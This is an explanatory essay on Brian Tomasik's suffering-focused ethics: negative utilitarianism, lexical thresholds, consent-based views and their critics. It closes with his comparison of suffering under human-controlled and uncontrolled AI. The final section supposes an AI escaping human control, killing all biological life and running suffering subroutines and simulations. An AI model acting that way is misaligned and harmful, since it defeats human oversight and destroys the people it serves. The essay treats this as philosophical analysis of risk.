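# Brian Tomasik's suffering-focused ethics and how it shapes his views on AI

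## Who Brian Tomasik is and why he puts extreme suffering first

Brian Tomasik is an American essayist who writes about ethics, animal welfare and the far future. He holds that preventing extreme suffering matters far more than creating happiness. Tomasik graduated from Swarthmore College in 2009 with a computer science major, and until 2013 he was a software engineer at Microsoft, where he worked on the relevance of Bing's search results. That year he helped set up a think tank that looks for ways to reduce suffering in the far future. Its original name was the Foundational Research Institute, and it is now the Center on Long-Term Risk. He raised the institute's entire budget for 2015 and hired its first full-time employee.

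Most of his writing appears on his own website, Essays on Reducing Suffering. In its *History of This Website*, he describes his younger self as "a very ordinary utilitarian" in the manner of the philosopher Peter Singer, who thought creating new happiness was a moral priority. His view changed in 2006, when he read David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through technology, and met a friend who felt that no happiness could outweigh extreme suffering. Pearce also reserved Tomasik's first web domain for him. In 2008 Tomasik renamed the site from "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism" to "Essays on Reducing Suffering".

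Tomasik first wrote under the pen name Alan Dawrst. In *Worlds of Suffering*, a 2008 interview with The Hoover Hog, he put the number of insects at 10^18 and the probability that insects can suffer at about 0.2. He pointed out that even at a probability of one in a million, the expected number of suffering insects would be more than a hundred times the number of humans. He also multiplies small probabilities by enormous numbers in his work on AI.

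Classical utilitarianism holds that we should maximize happiness minus suffering, weighting the two equally, so that a unit of happiness for one being cancels a unit of suffering for another. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering, especially severe suffering. *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) notes that most of these views leave room for other values too. Knutsson and Vinding, two writers who defend such views, hold that a view can be more or less suffering-focused. Negative utilitarianism is at the strict end. In its pure form, it counts suffering as bad and happiness as neutral, and aims to minimize total suffering. Tomasik favors a threshold version, on which small pains matter little but some suffering is too bad for any happiness to make up for. He suggests setting the threshold at the point where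 the sufferer would no longer consent to go on, though he admits that this test has problems.

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all that has occurred on Earth. The Center on Long-Term Risk takes such risks seriously because the future might contain an astronomical number of sentient beings, and technological or evolutionary forces could fill many of their lives with severe suffering.

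### "The Horror of Suffering"

Tomasik opens "The Horror of Suffering", one of the Essays on Reducing Suffering, with two occasions that overwhelmed him. On a walk he saw winged ants all over the sidewalk, some already crushed, and wondered whether to move the rest out of pedestrians' way, but there were too many. Soon afterwards he read about patients who wake up during surgery, which he says happens to 0.01% of the US population every year, or some 30,000 people. One of them, Carol Weihrer, woke while surgeons were removing a diseased eye. She tried to kick, scream or move anything to alert them, but could not. Eleven years later she still had post-traumatic stress disorder and could sleep only for short periods.

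Tomasik's next argument concerns the intensity of suffering, which the surgery illustrates, rather than the number of victims, which the ants illustrate. Animals often weigh pain against reward. They leave a warm shelter to look for food in the cold, and crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to give up a good shell than a poor one. Tomasik thinks that above some level of agony, the brain can no longer make these trade-offs, all of the organism's resources go into escape, and no benefit can outweigh what it is enduring. He quotes O'Brien, the torturer in George Orwell's *1984*, who tells his prisoner that for everyone there is something unendurable. Tomasik concludes that for an organism in that state, no amount of future pleasure could match the badness of what it is going through, and he means this as "literally true".

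Comfortable readers tend not to believe this, which Tomasik attributes to an empathy gap. People who are not in agony, he argues, cannot internalize how bad it is. His example is Erich "Mancow" Muller, a Chicago radio host who underwent waterboarding to show that it was not torture and came out convinced that it was. Past suffering does not reliably close the gap, since memories fade and drugs can erase them. In a survey of endoscopists in southern Germany that Tomasik cites, 98% thought that patients under the sedative midazolam feel pain but do not remember it, and 48% reported screaming. He therefore distrusts people who accept torture in the abstract or who look back and say it was worth it, and he gives more weight to judgments people make during the pain.

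The psychological claim is plausible, but the moral claim needs a further step, because people acting on a strong impulse often give up more than they should. Andrew McKnight raised this objection with Tomasik, using addiction as an example. Tomasik accepts much of it in "Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?", another of the Essays on Reducing Suffering. He writes that if one looks at brain processes instead of choices, the changes during extreme torture are presumably not infinitely different from those during moderate suffering.

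He also grants that the argument can be reversed, since a pleasure might be so intense that the person feeling it would accept an eternity of suffering to prolong it briefly. The philosopher Toby Ord had urged him to value experiences on the organism's own scale, but an organism in agony and the same organism in bliss would value this trade in conflicting ways, and a calm person choosing in advance would value it differently again. Tomasik finds no impartial way to judge between them. He sides with the one in agony and presents this as taking a stand.

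One critic objected that Tomasik's own experiences had biased him about how bad suffering is, and compared him to someone who went hungry as a child and now keeps a year's supply of food in the basement. Tomasik replied that people keep some of the attitudes their lives have given them as moral values and discard others, and that someone who discarded all of them might end up caring about paperclips. "My moral biases are what make me me," he wrote. He also doesn't want his values to change in the future. If his future self cared less about suffering, he would regard that as a failure, much as another altruist would if their future self spent everything on cars and mansions.

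The reply is a fair defense of keeping a value one already has, because where a value came from does not by itself show that it is mistaken. But a critic who has had a happier life can defend their own outlook the same way, and the reply gives that critic no reason to change it.

### Whether pain is stronger than pleasure

Tomasik begins "Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?" with necklacing, a practice in South Africa in the 1980s in which attackers forced a gasoline-filled tire around a victim and set it alight. The victim could take 20 minutes to die. He is sure that no amount of happiness cancels this out. He argues that preventing extreme suffering comes first, even though such suffering is not by its nature stronger than any happiness.

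Tomasik agrees that in evolved animals, the worst pains are stronger than the best pleasures. Most people can't think of any emotional event for which they would accept torture of the same length. He takes his explanation from Carl Shulman, who wrote about the question in *Are Pain and Pleasure Equally Energy-Efficient?* (2012). The worst single event for an animal ends all of its future reproduction, while the best gives it some chance of starting one pregnancy, or a rise in status that may help it find mates later. Natural selection would therefore have favored a much stronger signal for the worst events than for the best.

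A designed mind need not inherit this imbalance. Tomasik compares the components of suffering and happiness and finds that most come in pairs. Pain makes an animal less inclined to repeat what it did, and pleasure makes it more inclined. Pain leaves traumatic memories and pleasure leaves joyful ones. Pain also leads to planning to make the experience stop, while pleasure leads to planning to make it continue. Hormones and bodily reactions fit the pattern less well, but he doubts that they make up most of what matters morally.

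He also applies the idea to a very simple learning program whose rewards run from 0 to 1. If the neutral point is 0.5, a reward of 0.3 followed by one of 0.7 is worth the same to the program as two rewards of 0.5, because the pain of 0.2 and the pleasure of 0.2 cancel. But nothing in the program determines the neutral point. If it is 1 instead, nearly everything the program experiences counts as suffering. Tomasik expects the line between good and bad experience to be clearer for minds as complex as ours, and he thinks it plausible that such a mind could meaningfully report a bliss as intense as the pain of torture. The report would have to reflect what was happening inside the mind, since any computer can print a sentence claiming such bliss.

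Simon Knutsson, one of the two writers on suffering-focused ethics above, shares Tomasik's priorities but would concede less, because he doubts that the comparison makes sense. By default, Shulman expected the best possible hardware for pleasure to produce as many units of pleasure per joule as the best hardware for pain would produce units of pain. Knutsson (2017) asks what these units are. Nobody would know how to compare "fearons" of fear with "pridons" of pride, and he sees no account of pleasure and pain that avoids the same problem. His doubt also applies to Tomasik's position, since calling a bliss "as strong as" torture presupposes some common measure.

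Because of this concession, Tomasik's view isn't undermined by the most common explanation of why people put suffering first, which is that evolution has left them able to imagine terrible pain but only moderate joy. If his view depended on pain being stronger than pleasure, engineers could refute it by building a sufficiently happy machine, but he bases it on moral urgency. Knutsson and Vinding explain this urgency by observing that people speak of emergencies, and of someone desperately needing help, when there is misery to relieve, but hardly ever when a person with no problems could be having a more pleasant time. Failing to create a happy being, unlike failing to prevent torture, leaves no victim who could complain.

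### One tortured, two blissful

Tomasik tests this with a thought experiment. Pressing a button would create three person-like minds, one in torture and two in bliss, with the torture and the bliss roughly equal in strength. You could do nothing to help the tortured one afterwards. A classical utilitarian would press the button, because two units of happiness minus one of suffering leaves a surplus of one. To Tomasik it "feels obvious" that nobody should press it, and he suspects that at least half of people would agree, though he had not run a survey when he wrote this.

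Refusing to press the button separates Tomasik from classical utilitarians, but it doesn't show that no amount of happiness could compensate for torture. If suffering counts *w* times as much as happiness, the total after pressing is 2 − *w*, which is negative whenever *w* is greater than 2. Someone who thinks suffering counts three times as much as happiness will therefore refuse, but will press the button if the machine offers four blissful minds instead of two. The claim that nothing could compensate for torture needs other arguments, including Tomasik's suggestion that the sufferer's own consent marks the limit.

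Tomasik considers several reasons people might refuse that don't depend on giving suffering priority. One is that they may be unable to imagine bliss as strong as torture, so they compare a vivid horror with a vague pleasure. He proposes reducing both until they are imaginable, and gives the example of a prisoner's fear under interrogation and a couple's kiss after a long separation. He admits that the fear is probably still more intense, second for second, than the joy. Reducing the pain also creates a difficulty that he doesn't address at this point. He has little objection to milder pains that a person accepts for the sake of later pleasure, so the reduced example is closer to the cases where his own conviction is weakest.

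People might also think it unfair for one mind to suffer for the pleasure of two others. Another version of the button removes this unfairness by having a single person alternate between one hour of torture and two hours of bliss. Tomasik expects that more people would press the button in this case, but he would not. He argues that during the torture the person wishes not to exist, even while knowing that bliss is coming, and that nothing ever compensates the person as they are at that instant. He calls this a person-moment and treats it as having its own moral claim. Most of us think of claims as belonging to whole people, who can reasonably accept a bad afternoon for the sake of a good year. A reader who thinks so even about torture will find the single-person version much less persuasive.

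The last worry is that pressing the button creates a torture victim, and people might recoil from doing that while tolerating the same outcome if they merely allowed it. Tomasik accepts that fewer people might choose nonexistence if the three minds already existed and the button would make them vanish. He replies that the original version is closer to the real choice, because he expects most future suffering to come from humans actively spreading computing power through the galaxy. That forecast supports the relevance of the original version, but it leaves open whether people refuse because they think suffering outweighs happiness or because they object to inflicting suffering themselves. Someone with only the second motive could refuse to build such minds and still feel no duty to stop others from building them.

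### Happy beings, paperclips and "no right answer"

The disagreement about the button rests on a more basic one about whether a universe without happy beings lacks anything. Defenders of creating happy beings often say that such beings would be glad to exist. Tomasik replies that paperclip maximizers, imaginary machines from writing on AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, would be glad of a universe full of paperclips, yet nobody thinks it urgent to create the machines or the paperclips. He sees no morally relevant difference between the two desires except the "ideological prejudices" of whoever is judging, and he notes that people who never exist are not sad about it. He gives some weight to creating happiness because people alive today care about it, and he admits that he sometimes thinks creating wonderful experiences would be "cool", though never urgent.

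A classical utilitarian can reply that happiness feels good to whoever has it, whereas a paperclip involves no feeling at all. If the machine's gladness were a real feeling, it would count too. The comparison refutes the argument that appeals to what possible people would want if they were real, but it doesn't refute the belief that happiness is valuable in itself, because that belief never rested on gratitude.

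Tomasik applies the charge of prejudice to himself. He writes that his focus on suffering very likely comes from the evolved strength of pain, and that he might have put pleasure first in a world with mild pains and overwhelming pleasures. This does not trouble him, because brains could have developed countless different values, and he cares about what he now cares about. He says there is "no right answer" about whether to create happy people or how much that matters, only differing intuitions.

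Tomasik is a moral anti-realist, meaning he thinks no moral truths exist independently of what anyone cares about. In *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, he defends this view against a wager. Let *P* be the probability that moral truths exist. If nothing matters without them, an action's expected value is *P* times its value given moral truth, plus (1 − *P*) times zero, so we may as well act as though moral truths exist. Tomasik rejects the assumption that actions have zero value without moral truths, because things would still matter to people, just as atheists are still kind. If someone published the moral truth in a book, he would read it out of interest but feel no obligation to obey it.

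Given this position, no critic can show that Tomasik has the wrong values, and even an accurate account of where they came from doesn't make him give them up. In *Is My Suffering Focus a Bias*, a later essay from Essays on Reducing Suffering, he responds to the complaint that he cannot imagine extreme happiness by saying that he feels little motivation to force himself to care more about it. He acknowledges that some people find the failure to create astronomical numbers of happy lives as horrifying as he finds torture, and by the same reasoning he has no grounds for telling them they are wrong. As early as 2008, he told The Hoover Hog that nothing he could say to a paperclip maximizer would make it start caring about suffering.

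Other suffering-focused writers try to claim more. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding asks what could justify treating happiness and suffering as morally symmetric, and puts the burden of proof on those who do. He points out that symmetry would in theory make it right to torture some beings for the pleasure of others. That is a serious difficulty for anyone who finds the implication intolerable, but a utilitarian can accept it without contradiction. At that point Vinding, too, is appealing to an intuition he hopes the reader shares.

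Tomasik tries to persuade readers by bringing them closer to the suffering itself, so his essays contain patients' testimony and links to footage of a man burning alive. He also tries to show readers that they are closer to his view than they thought. He points to similar ideas in Buddhism, in the widespread belief that it is wrong to create a miserable being but not wrong to fail to create a happy one, and in Ursula K. Le Guin's story of Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of a single child. This kind of persuasion works only on people who already give suffering some special weight. He seems to have had them in mind when he renamed his website. He explained in Essays on Reducing Suffering that the word "utilitarianism" put many readers off, whereas almost everyone supports reducing suffering.

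## Whether any amount of happiness could outweigh a day of torture

People who give suffering special weight must still decide how much weight to give it, and whether any amount of happiness could outweigh the worst suffering. Tomasik (2013) addresses this in "Three Types of Negative Utilitarianism", which he has since revised on Essays on Reducing Suffering. He writes there that he does not know which kind of negative utilitarian he is, though elsewhere he leans toward a threshold view. He finds three claims intuitive, but they contradict one another.

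### Three intuitions that conflict

The small-pains intuition is that happiness can outweigh small pains. Tomasik would accept mild nausea for extra days with a good friend. The finitude intuition is that no pain is infinitely worse than any other. The hell intuition is that no number of days in heaven could make up for one day in hell, which he pictures as drowning in lava all day with his ability to feel pain intact.

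He derives the contradiction by assuming that the value of experiences grows in proportion to their number. Let *h* be the badness of a day in hell and *p* the badness of a bout of nausea. The finitude intuition implies that *h* is no greater than *N* × *p* for some finite number *N*. The small-pains intuition implies that some amount of happiness has a value *g* greater than *p*. So *N* × *g* is greater than *N* × *p*, which is at least *h*. Enough happiness therefore outweighs the day in hell, which contradicts the hell intuition.

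Each way of escaping the contradiction leads to a different view. Dropping the small-pains intuition gives pure negative utilitarianism. Dropping finitude gives lexical-threshold negative utilitarianism, on which suffering above some intensity is worse than any amount of milder suffering, and no happiness can outweigh it. Dropping the hell intuition gives negative-leaning utilitarianism, on which happiness counts but suffering counts vastly more. Tomasik's example is a minute in a brazen bull, a hollow metal bull in which ancient torturers supposedly roasted victims. On the negative-leaning view, millions of years of happy life might make up for that minute.

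| Intuition dropped | Resulting view | Can happiness outweigh mild nausea? | Can happiness outweigh a day in hell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pains | Pure negative utilitarianism | No | No |
| Finitude | Lexical-threshold negative utilitarianism | Yes | No |
| Hell | Negative-leaning utilitarianism | Yes | Yes, in a vast enough amount |

Tomasik can see why someone would give up any of the three. If he didn't exist, he wouldn't mind missing the good days with his friend, and he suspects he wants them partly because he already exists. He concedes that the hell intuition may be a case of scope neglect, in which people's feelings don't keep pace with large numbers, but however long he thinks about it, he still feels that nothing could compensate him.

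### Burning, dust specks and hot water

He argues for finitude with a sequence of burns: 1 day at 1000°C, then 10 days at 999°C, then 100 days at 998°C, and so on. Each step lowers the temperature by one degree and makes the burning last ten times as long. After 950 steps, the burning lasts 10^950 days at 50°C, which is still uncomfortably hot. The universe is only about 5 × 10^12 days old. Each stage seems worse than the one before, since a tenfold increase in duration matters more than a single degree. If so, the last stage is worse than the first, and the day in hell is only finitely many times as bad as a day at 50°C.

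The philosopher Larry Temkin rejects arguments of this kind by denying that "worse than" is transitive, meaning that it carries over from step to step. Tomasik finds that too absurd. He doubts the argument because the brain may switch to a fundamentally different way of working at some temperature between 1000°C and 50°C. Someone could then regard everything below that temperature as lexically less bad.

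Dropping the small-pains intuition would remove the contradiction, but Tomasik doubts that this intuition is at fault, because a similar problem arises even when no happiness is involved. In the "torture versus dust specks" dilemma, either one person suffers 50 years of torture or 3↑↑↑3 people each get a speck of dust in the eye. That number is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. If torture is only finitely many times as bad as a speck, the specks are worse. Most people who share the hell intuition will find this conclusion hard to accept, and pure negative utilitarianism does not help them avoid it.

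A defender of lexical thresholds can answer that "unbearable" and "barely noticeable" are different conditions even if a smooth series of states connects them. Tomasik makes the distinction precise with a thought experiment. A person gets a large reward for staying in contact with hot water for one minute, but can press a button at any time to stop the pain and forfeit the reward. At 40°C they would presumably last the minute, but at 150°C they would not. If someone ran an exact simulation of this person at every whole degree in between (which Tomasik says would be extremely unethical), each run would have a definite result. The pattern might be irregular, with the person pressing the button at 55, 57 and 58°C and at every temperature above 60°C.

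The cutoff would vary with the person, their mood and the size of the reward, so "unbearable" remains vague. Tomasik recognizes that this vagueness can be used as an objection to lexical thresholds. Perhaps even a dust speck is unbearable to a minuscule degree, in which case 3↑↑↑3 specks are again worse than the torture. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of thresholds must draw an arbitrary line, say at 81.3°C instead of 81.2°C.

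The test also doesn't establish a lexical view, because pressing the button shows only that the pain outweighed this particular reward. A person whose pain rose smoothly with temperature would press it too, once the pain outweighed the reward, and would hold out longer for a larger one. Lexical-threshold negative utilitarianism requires a temperature at which no reward of any size would keep the person in the water.

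### Whether the choice matters in practice

Tomasik is content to leave the question open because he thinks all three views lead to roughly the same practical conclusions. Let *r* be the ratio of happiness to suffering in humanity's expected future, as a traditional utilitarian would measure it, and let *w* be the weight on suffering. For each unit of suffering, the future is worth *r* − *w*, so it is good only if *r* exceeds *w*. Tomasik puts *r* at perhaps 1 to 10 and certainly no more than 1,000. Even as a negative-leaning utilitarian, he would set *w* above 1,000,000. With *r* at 1,000 and *w* at only 1,000,000, the future is worth −999,000 per unit of suffering. Pure and lexical-threshold negative utilitarians would also judge such a future bad, assuming some of its suffering is extreme.

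The agreement depends on how extreme his weight is. Someone with *w* = 5 gives suffering priority and would refuse to press the button that creates one tortured mind and two blissful ones. But if *r* is 10, this person values the future at 10 − 5 = 5 and welcomes it. If *r* is 1, the value is −4. For anyone with a moderate weight, the conclusion therefore depends on the forecast for *r*, and only a weight above 1,000 guarantees Tomasik's conclusion across his whole range of *r*.

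His ceiling on *r* is a guess, though a simple model makes it easier to believe. Suppose the future will be either entirely happy or entirely miserable, and equally large and intense either way. Then *r* exceeds 1,000 only if the chance of the miserable future is below about 1 in 1,000, and exceeds a million only if that chance is below 1 in a million. Few people could claim to be that confident. The case for the ceiling is weaker if happy futures would be far larger than miserable ones.

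The three views also disagree about a future in which people suffer nothing worse than nausea and are otherwise very happy. A pure negative utilitarian would still call it bad, while a lexical-threshold one could call it good. So when Tomasik claims that the choice among the views hardly matters, he is assuming that extreme suffering will continue. He makes a similar assumption about priorities, which is that extreme suffering is not astronomically rarer than mild suffering. He says he might care vastly more about extreme suffering even as a pure negative utilitarian, so that view might not lead him to spend more effort on mild suffering, as one might expect.

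### Letting the sufferer set the threshold

Tomasik uses the traditional utilitarian's units because he thinks there is no objective measure of how much happiness or suffering a being has. Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), argues that measurement is a problem for any view that simply gives suffering more weight. Such a view needs a common scale, and the only workable one he can find is how much an experience adds to or takes from a person's own wellbeing. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness. If suffering is multiplied by a weight *w*, the trade is worth 10 − 5*w*, so any weight above 2 makes it morally bad even though it benefits everyone. At Tomasik's weight of a million, the trade would need to bring more than 5 million units of happiness to be acceptable.

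Tomasik's answer is consent-based negative utilitarianism, his most developed proposal for where to put a threshold. On this view, no happiness can outweigh suffering if the sufferer, at that moment, would give up all future rewards to end it, but happiness can outweigh any pain the person would choose to go on enduring. In "Does Negative Utilitarianism Override Individual Preferences?", a later essay from Essays on Reducing Suffering, he grants that Ord's trade is fine, and maybe even good, if everyone endorses it throughout, including while they suffer. The people in pain are then volunteering for the sake of their later selves. He adds that real cases are rarely so pure. Ord mentions going to the gym, but Tomasik exercises mainly to avoid feeling agitated and stressed.

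The case changes if the person withdraws consent partway through. Tomasik imagines someone who undergoes ten excruciating minutes for a later reward and stands by the decision for nine and a half of them, but during the worst half-minute wishes they had never agreed. Under strict consent-based negative utilitarianism, this trade is wrong, and so is creating 100 people if 99 would be glad to exist and one would wish never to have been born. Ord's advice to use the sufferer's own scale doesn't settle the ten-minute case, because that person has two conflicting preferences and following either overrides the other.

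Carl Shulman objects that such views override people's wishes. Many concentration-camp victims wanted to live, and he argues that anyone who killed them to spare them suffering, when they would otherwise have escaped later, would be their enemy. Tomasik agrees if the victim was glad to exist at every moment. But if the victim at some moment wished never to have been born, he thinks the objection is unfair, because the person's own wishes conflict.

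Always siding with the wish not to exist means counting almost every life as bad, because almost everyone has moments of wishing this. Tomasik finds this excessive for brief low moods and suggests a weaker version. He pictures each moment as an arrow that points up if the person endorses existing and down if they reject it, with its length showing how strongly. Downward arrows count for much more, but enough upward ones can still outweigh them. This version is more believable, but it reintroduces the possibility that enough happiness could outweigh agony, which brings it close to negative-leaning utilitarianism.

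Ord also finds it strange that two nearly identical levels of suffering could differ infinitely in badness. Tomasik replies in Essays on Reducing Suffering that the break arises naturally at the point where a person would press "Stop" instead of "Continue". This gives a reason for where to draw the line, but it doesn't explain why the pain just past the line should matter so much more than the pain just before it, when the two feel almost the same.

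The consent test is also hard to apply to small pains. Someone who gets nothing in return for a pinprick has no selfish reason to agree to it, so the test would count the pinprick as unbearable. To fix this, Tomasik imagines that the person will go on to live through all the pleasures and pains in the world, and asks whether they would accept the pinprick on those terms. Most people would, but someone indifferent to paradise might still refuse. He also admits that the idea of one human brain having every creature's experiences is not quite coherent.

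Nobody can ask babies or animals for consent, and they may not be able to reflect on whether their lives are good overall. Tomasik suggests that a fish in pain may simply want the pain to stop, and that this might count as rejecting existence. Taken strictly, the suggestion would make even a fish's mild discomfort impossible to outweigh, although he introduced the threshold to keep small pains from mattering so much. Human consent has a related problem, since parts of a brain may object while the part that controls speech agrees.

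Elliot Olds proposed a variant that separates wanting the pain to stop from regretting the deal. The tortured person can choose between not existing and a "reset", which restores their brain to its state just before they accepted the deal. The reset ends the pain at once, but they will then make the same choice and face the same torture. Choosing it would suggest that they still endorse the deal. Tomasik expects he would choose nonexistence, because he wouldn't want the torture to happen again, but he accepts that others might choose differently.

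Several readers pointed out to Tomasik that extreme pleasure supports a mirror-image view. "Consent-based positive utilitarianism" would approve any trade in which at least one person-moment finds the pleasure too good to give up, whatever suffering follows. His example is religious fundamentalists who have premarital sex despite believing that they may face eternal torture for it. He calls this view valid but counterintuitive. He again sides with the moment of agony based on his intuitions, because consent alone gives no reason to favor it over the moment of bliss.

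### Other arguments about lexical thresholds

*Against negative utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names Tomasik as a defender of lexical-threshold views and argues that these views fail against sequences like his own series of burns. The label fits what he says about suffering that nothing can compensate, but he is undecided. Ord gives a more general version of the objection. If each barely detectable step down from agony makes suffering only finitely less bad, then agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick, and since some amount of happiness can outweigh a pinprick, enough happiness can outweigh agony.

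Magnus Vinding answers Ord in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022). He argues that Ord assumes what he needs to prove, because representing all value with real numbers that add up already rules out lexical priority. A lexical view can hold that some suffering is worse than any number of lesser bads without calling it "infinitely worse". This is a good reply to Ord's point about finite multiples. Tomasik's burning sequence is harder to dismiss, since it needs only the judgment that each stage is worse than the one before and the assumption that "worse than" is transitive.

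In *Pessimism about the Future*, the philosopher Roger Crisp defends a threshold at one hour of severe torture by electric shock. He claims only that it is as reasonable to think no good could counterbalance such an hour as to think some good could. He replies to the sequence objection that we know a smooth head is bald and a hairy one is not, even if we can't say which hair makes the difference. The comparison helps show that torture and the pain of a hangnail can differ in kind. But it matters little whether a borderline head counts as bald, while on Crisp's view a slightly higher voltage can determine whether any amount of happiness could outweigh the torture.

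Crisp also considers dividing the hour of torture into 3,600 separate seconds, scattered across an enormously long and happy life. Refusing that life looks like a mistake. He suggests that a continuous hour of torture involves dread and despair that a single second is too short to contain, so the scattered seconds may leave out much of what makes the hour so bad. Tomasik can make less use of this reply because he gives each person-moment its own moral claim.

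In *The weight of suffering* (2022), Andreas Mogensen shows how someone could arrive at a lexical threshold without starting from the hell intuition. He considers whole lives instead of moments and uses two main premises. The torture premise is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The outweighing premise is that adding enough bad lives, even mildly bad ones, outweighs adding any number of good lives. He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking.

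The proof has two steps:

1. A single tortured life must be worse than any number of mildly bad lives. Otherwise it would be at least as good as some number *k* of them, and *m* tortured lives would be at least as good as *m* × *k* mildly bad ones. For a large enough *m*, this contradicts the torture premise.
2. Take any group of good lives and add enough mildly bad ones to make the world worse. Replacing all the mildly bad lives with one tortured life makes it worse still. The good lives therefore fail to compensate for even one tortured life.

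Mogensen does not endorse the result. He thinks its biggest problem is that it seems to support extinction. One way to avoid the result is to accept that enough mildly bad lives are worse than billions of lives of agony. Another is to hold that some lives are so good that they justify any number of mildly bad ones. His proof also connects dust specks more closely to the day in hell. Someone who thinks that no number of trivial harms is as bad as torture already accepts something like the torture premise. If they also think that enough trivial harms can outweigh any happiness, they are committed to a lexical threshold.

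A recent exchange concerns what such a threshold would require people to do. In *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, Max Alexander imagines a mugger who threatens to put one person through extreme suffering unless you inflict slightly less extreme suffering on a million others. Under a lexical view, you should agree, however many victims the mugger adds. Alexander then considers a threshold based on total suffering instead of intensity. Once the total is close to the threshold, stopping someone from stepping on a Lego brick becomes more important than bringing great joy to billions.

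Aaron Bergman, whose defense of such views Alexander was criticizing, replied that "barely less extreme" begs the question. He claims that suffering below the threshold feels extremely different from suffering above it, and that small reductions might never lead from one to the other. His analogy is subtracting 1/3 from 1, then 1/9, then 1/27 and so on, which brings the total toward 0.5 but never down to 0.2. Endless small steps can therefore fail to cross a gap, but the burning sequence reaches 50°C in only 950 steps. Bergman's reply works only if at least one degree along the way makes an enormous difference to how the burning feels. Tomasik thought that kind of change in the brain was possible but did not claim to have found it.

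One commenter on *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture*, another Forum post, tries to supply that change by dividing pain into five distinct phases, from background noise to agony. Another asks what could happen within 0.002°C that would make people choose an arbitrarily long time at the lower temperature over any time at the higher one. The first commenter objects that duration and intensity are not independent in a real nervous system, because prolonged pain makes it more sensitive. That may explain why the cases are hard to imagine, but the first commenter also accepts the result when the two are assumed to be independent, and would prevent a 10^-100 chance of one second of agony rather than 10^100 years of certain pain one phase below it.

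## Whether human-controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering

Tomasik judges humanity's expected future to be bad because of the weight he gives to suffering, but he is unsure whether human control of advanced AI would make it better or worse. In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, he gives a probability of only 52% that human-controlled AI would result in less expected suffering than uncontrolled AI, though he describes most of the numbers there as quick intuitive guesses. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding contrasts this figure with a common premise in debates about pausing AI development, that human control would obviously be better. Vinding notes that people have debated the question at some length without reaching a clear consensus.

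In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, first written in 2014, Tomasik uses "controlled AI" to mean any AI that a group of humans succeeds in controlling, whoever they are and whatever goals they give it. He avoids "friendly AI" because readers may think it means AI friendly to their own values, which would make it good by definition. He also likes that his category includes AIs controlled by evil humans, because solving the control problem makes those more likely too.

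### Digital minds after a takeover

Tomasik thinks an AI that escaped human control and killed all biological life could still cause suffering through what it built afterwards, a possibility missing from the popular picture in which suffering ends with biological life. Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would need robots to set up factories on other planets, virtual scientists to study physics and digital engineers to plan its expansion, and some of these might be able to suffer. He considers the paperclip maximizer almost certainly too simple, but useful until someone develops a more realistic scenario.

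Suffering subroutines are processes inside a larger computer system that may themselves suffer. Tomasik reasons that a robot that avoids danger using algorithms like an animal's may also have something like an animal's stress and fear when things go wrong. The AI could switch these responses off, for instance to make the robot more effective in battle. But a sufficiently intelligent robot might still find failing at its task extremely distressing.

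There are also reasons to expect few such minds. Once the factories exist, production might consist of fixed routines with few accidents, no hunger and no predators, and only a few supervisors would need much intelligence. Tomasik quotes Schneider's suggestion that a superintelligence might not need consciousness, because consciousness in humans is associated with novel tasks and a superintelligence would already have mastered everything. He broadly sympathizes with this idea but makes an exception for goals that require complex computation. Many human goals do, because people want novelty and rich experiences, so a future under human control might contain far more sentience than one full of paperclips.

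This comparison assumes that digital minds can suffer. Tomasik considers it chauvinistic to deny morally relevant consciousness to an agent far more intelligent than humans. A reader who disagrees can discard most of the entries in his estimates, leaving mainly those for wild animals and any life that new universes might contain.

### The "made-up" estimates

Tomasik assigns numbers, which he calls "made-up", to the suffering that a typical uncontrolled AI and a "human-inspired" one might cause. The units are arbitrary, with negative numbers for suffering and positive ones for suffering prevented. The last row adds up his entries.

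| Source of suffering | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | no entry |
| Preserving wild-animal suffering | no entry | −0.2 |
| Environmentalists' simulations of nature | no entry | −3 |
| Simulations that humans value for their own sake | no entry | −100 |
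| Sadists with computing power | no entry | −15 |
| Creating or enlarging universes | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | no entry | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

Tomasik expects more suffering in the subroutines of a human-inspired AI than in those of an uncontrolled AI such as a paperclip maximizer, even though human empathy might lead to more humane algorithms. He reasons that human values are varied and tend to need constant computation, whereas a paperclip needs none once it exists. But he expects a human-inspired AI's experiments to be somewhat less bad, because empathy would reduce the suffering they cause, as it already does in animal research.

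The experiments entry is large because an AI may be unable to learn about brains or ecosystems from simple models. Tomasik cites Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, which says that the behavior of some systems can be found only by running them step by step. The AI might therefore simulate such systems in large numbers and fine detail, without any digital equivalent of anesthesia. Computing power would limit how many it could run. Tomasik doubts that a computer smaller than a planet could simulate the planet's exact physics, so even an AI with billions of planets could simulate at most billions of worlds this way. A simulation could use less computing power by modeling only the planet's organisms in detail and most of the rest coarsely, but it would still include the organisms that could suffer.

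Both totals include a chance that the AI could manipulate physics to make the multiverse larger or longer-lasting, or to fit far more computation into it. Tomasik thinks humans would probably want this too, although some might object to re-creating the Holocaust in new parts of the cosmos. The −10 for strange projects, which he marks with a question mark, covers AI behavior humans would regard as crazy, such as devoting all its resources to finding out whether some button would give it astronomically more of what it wants.

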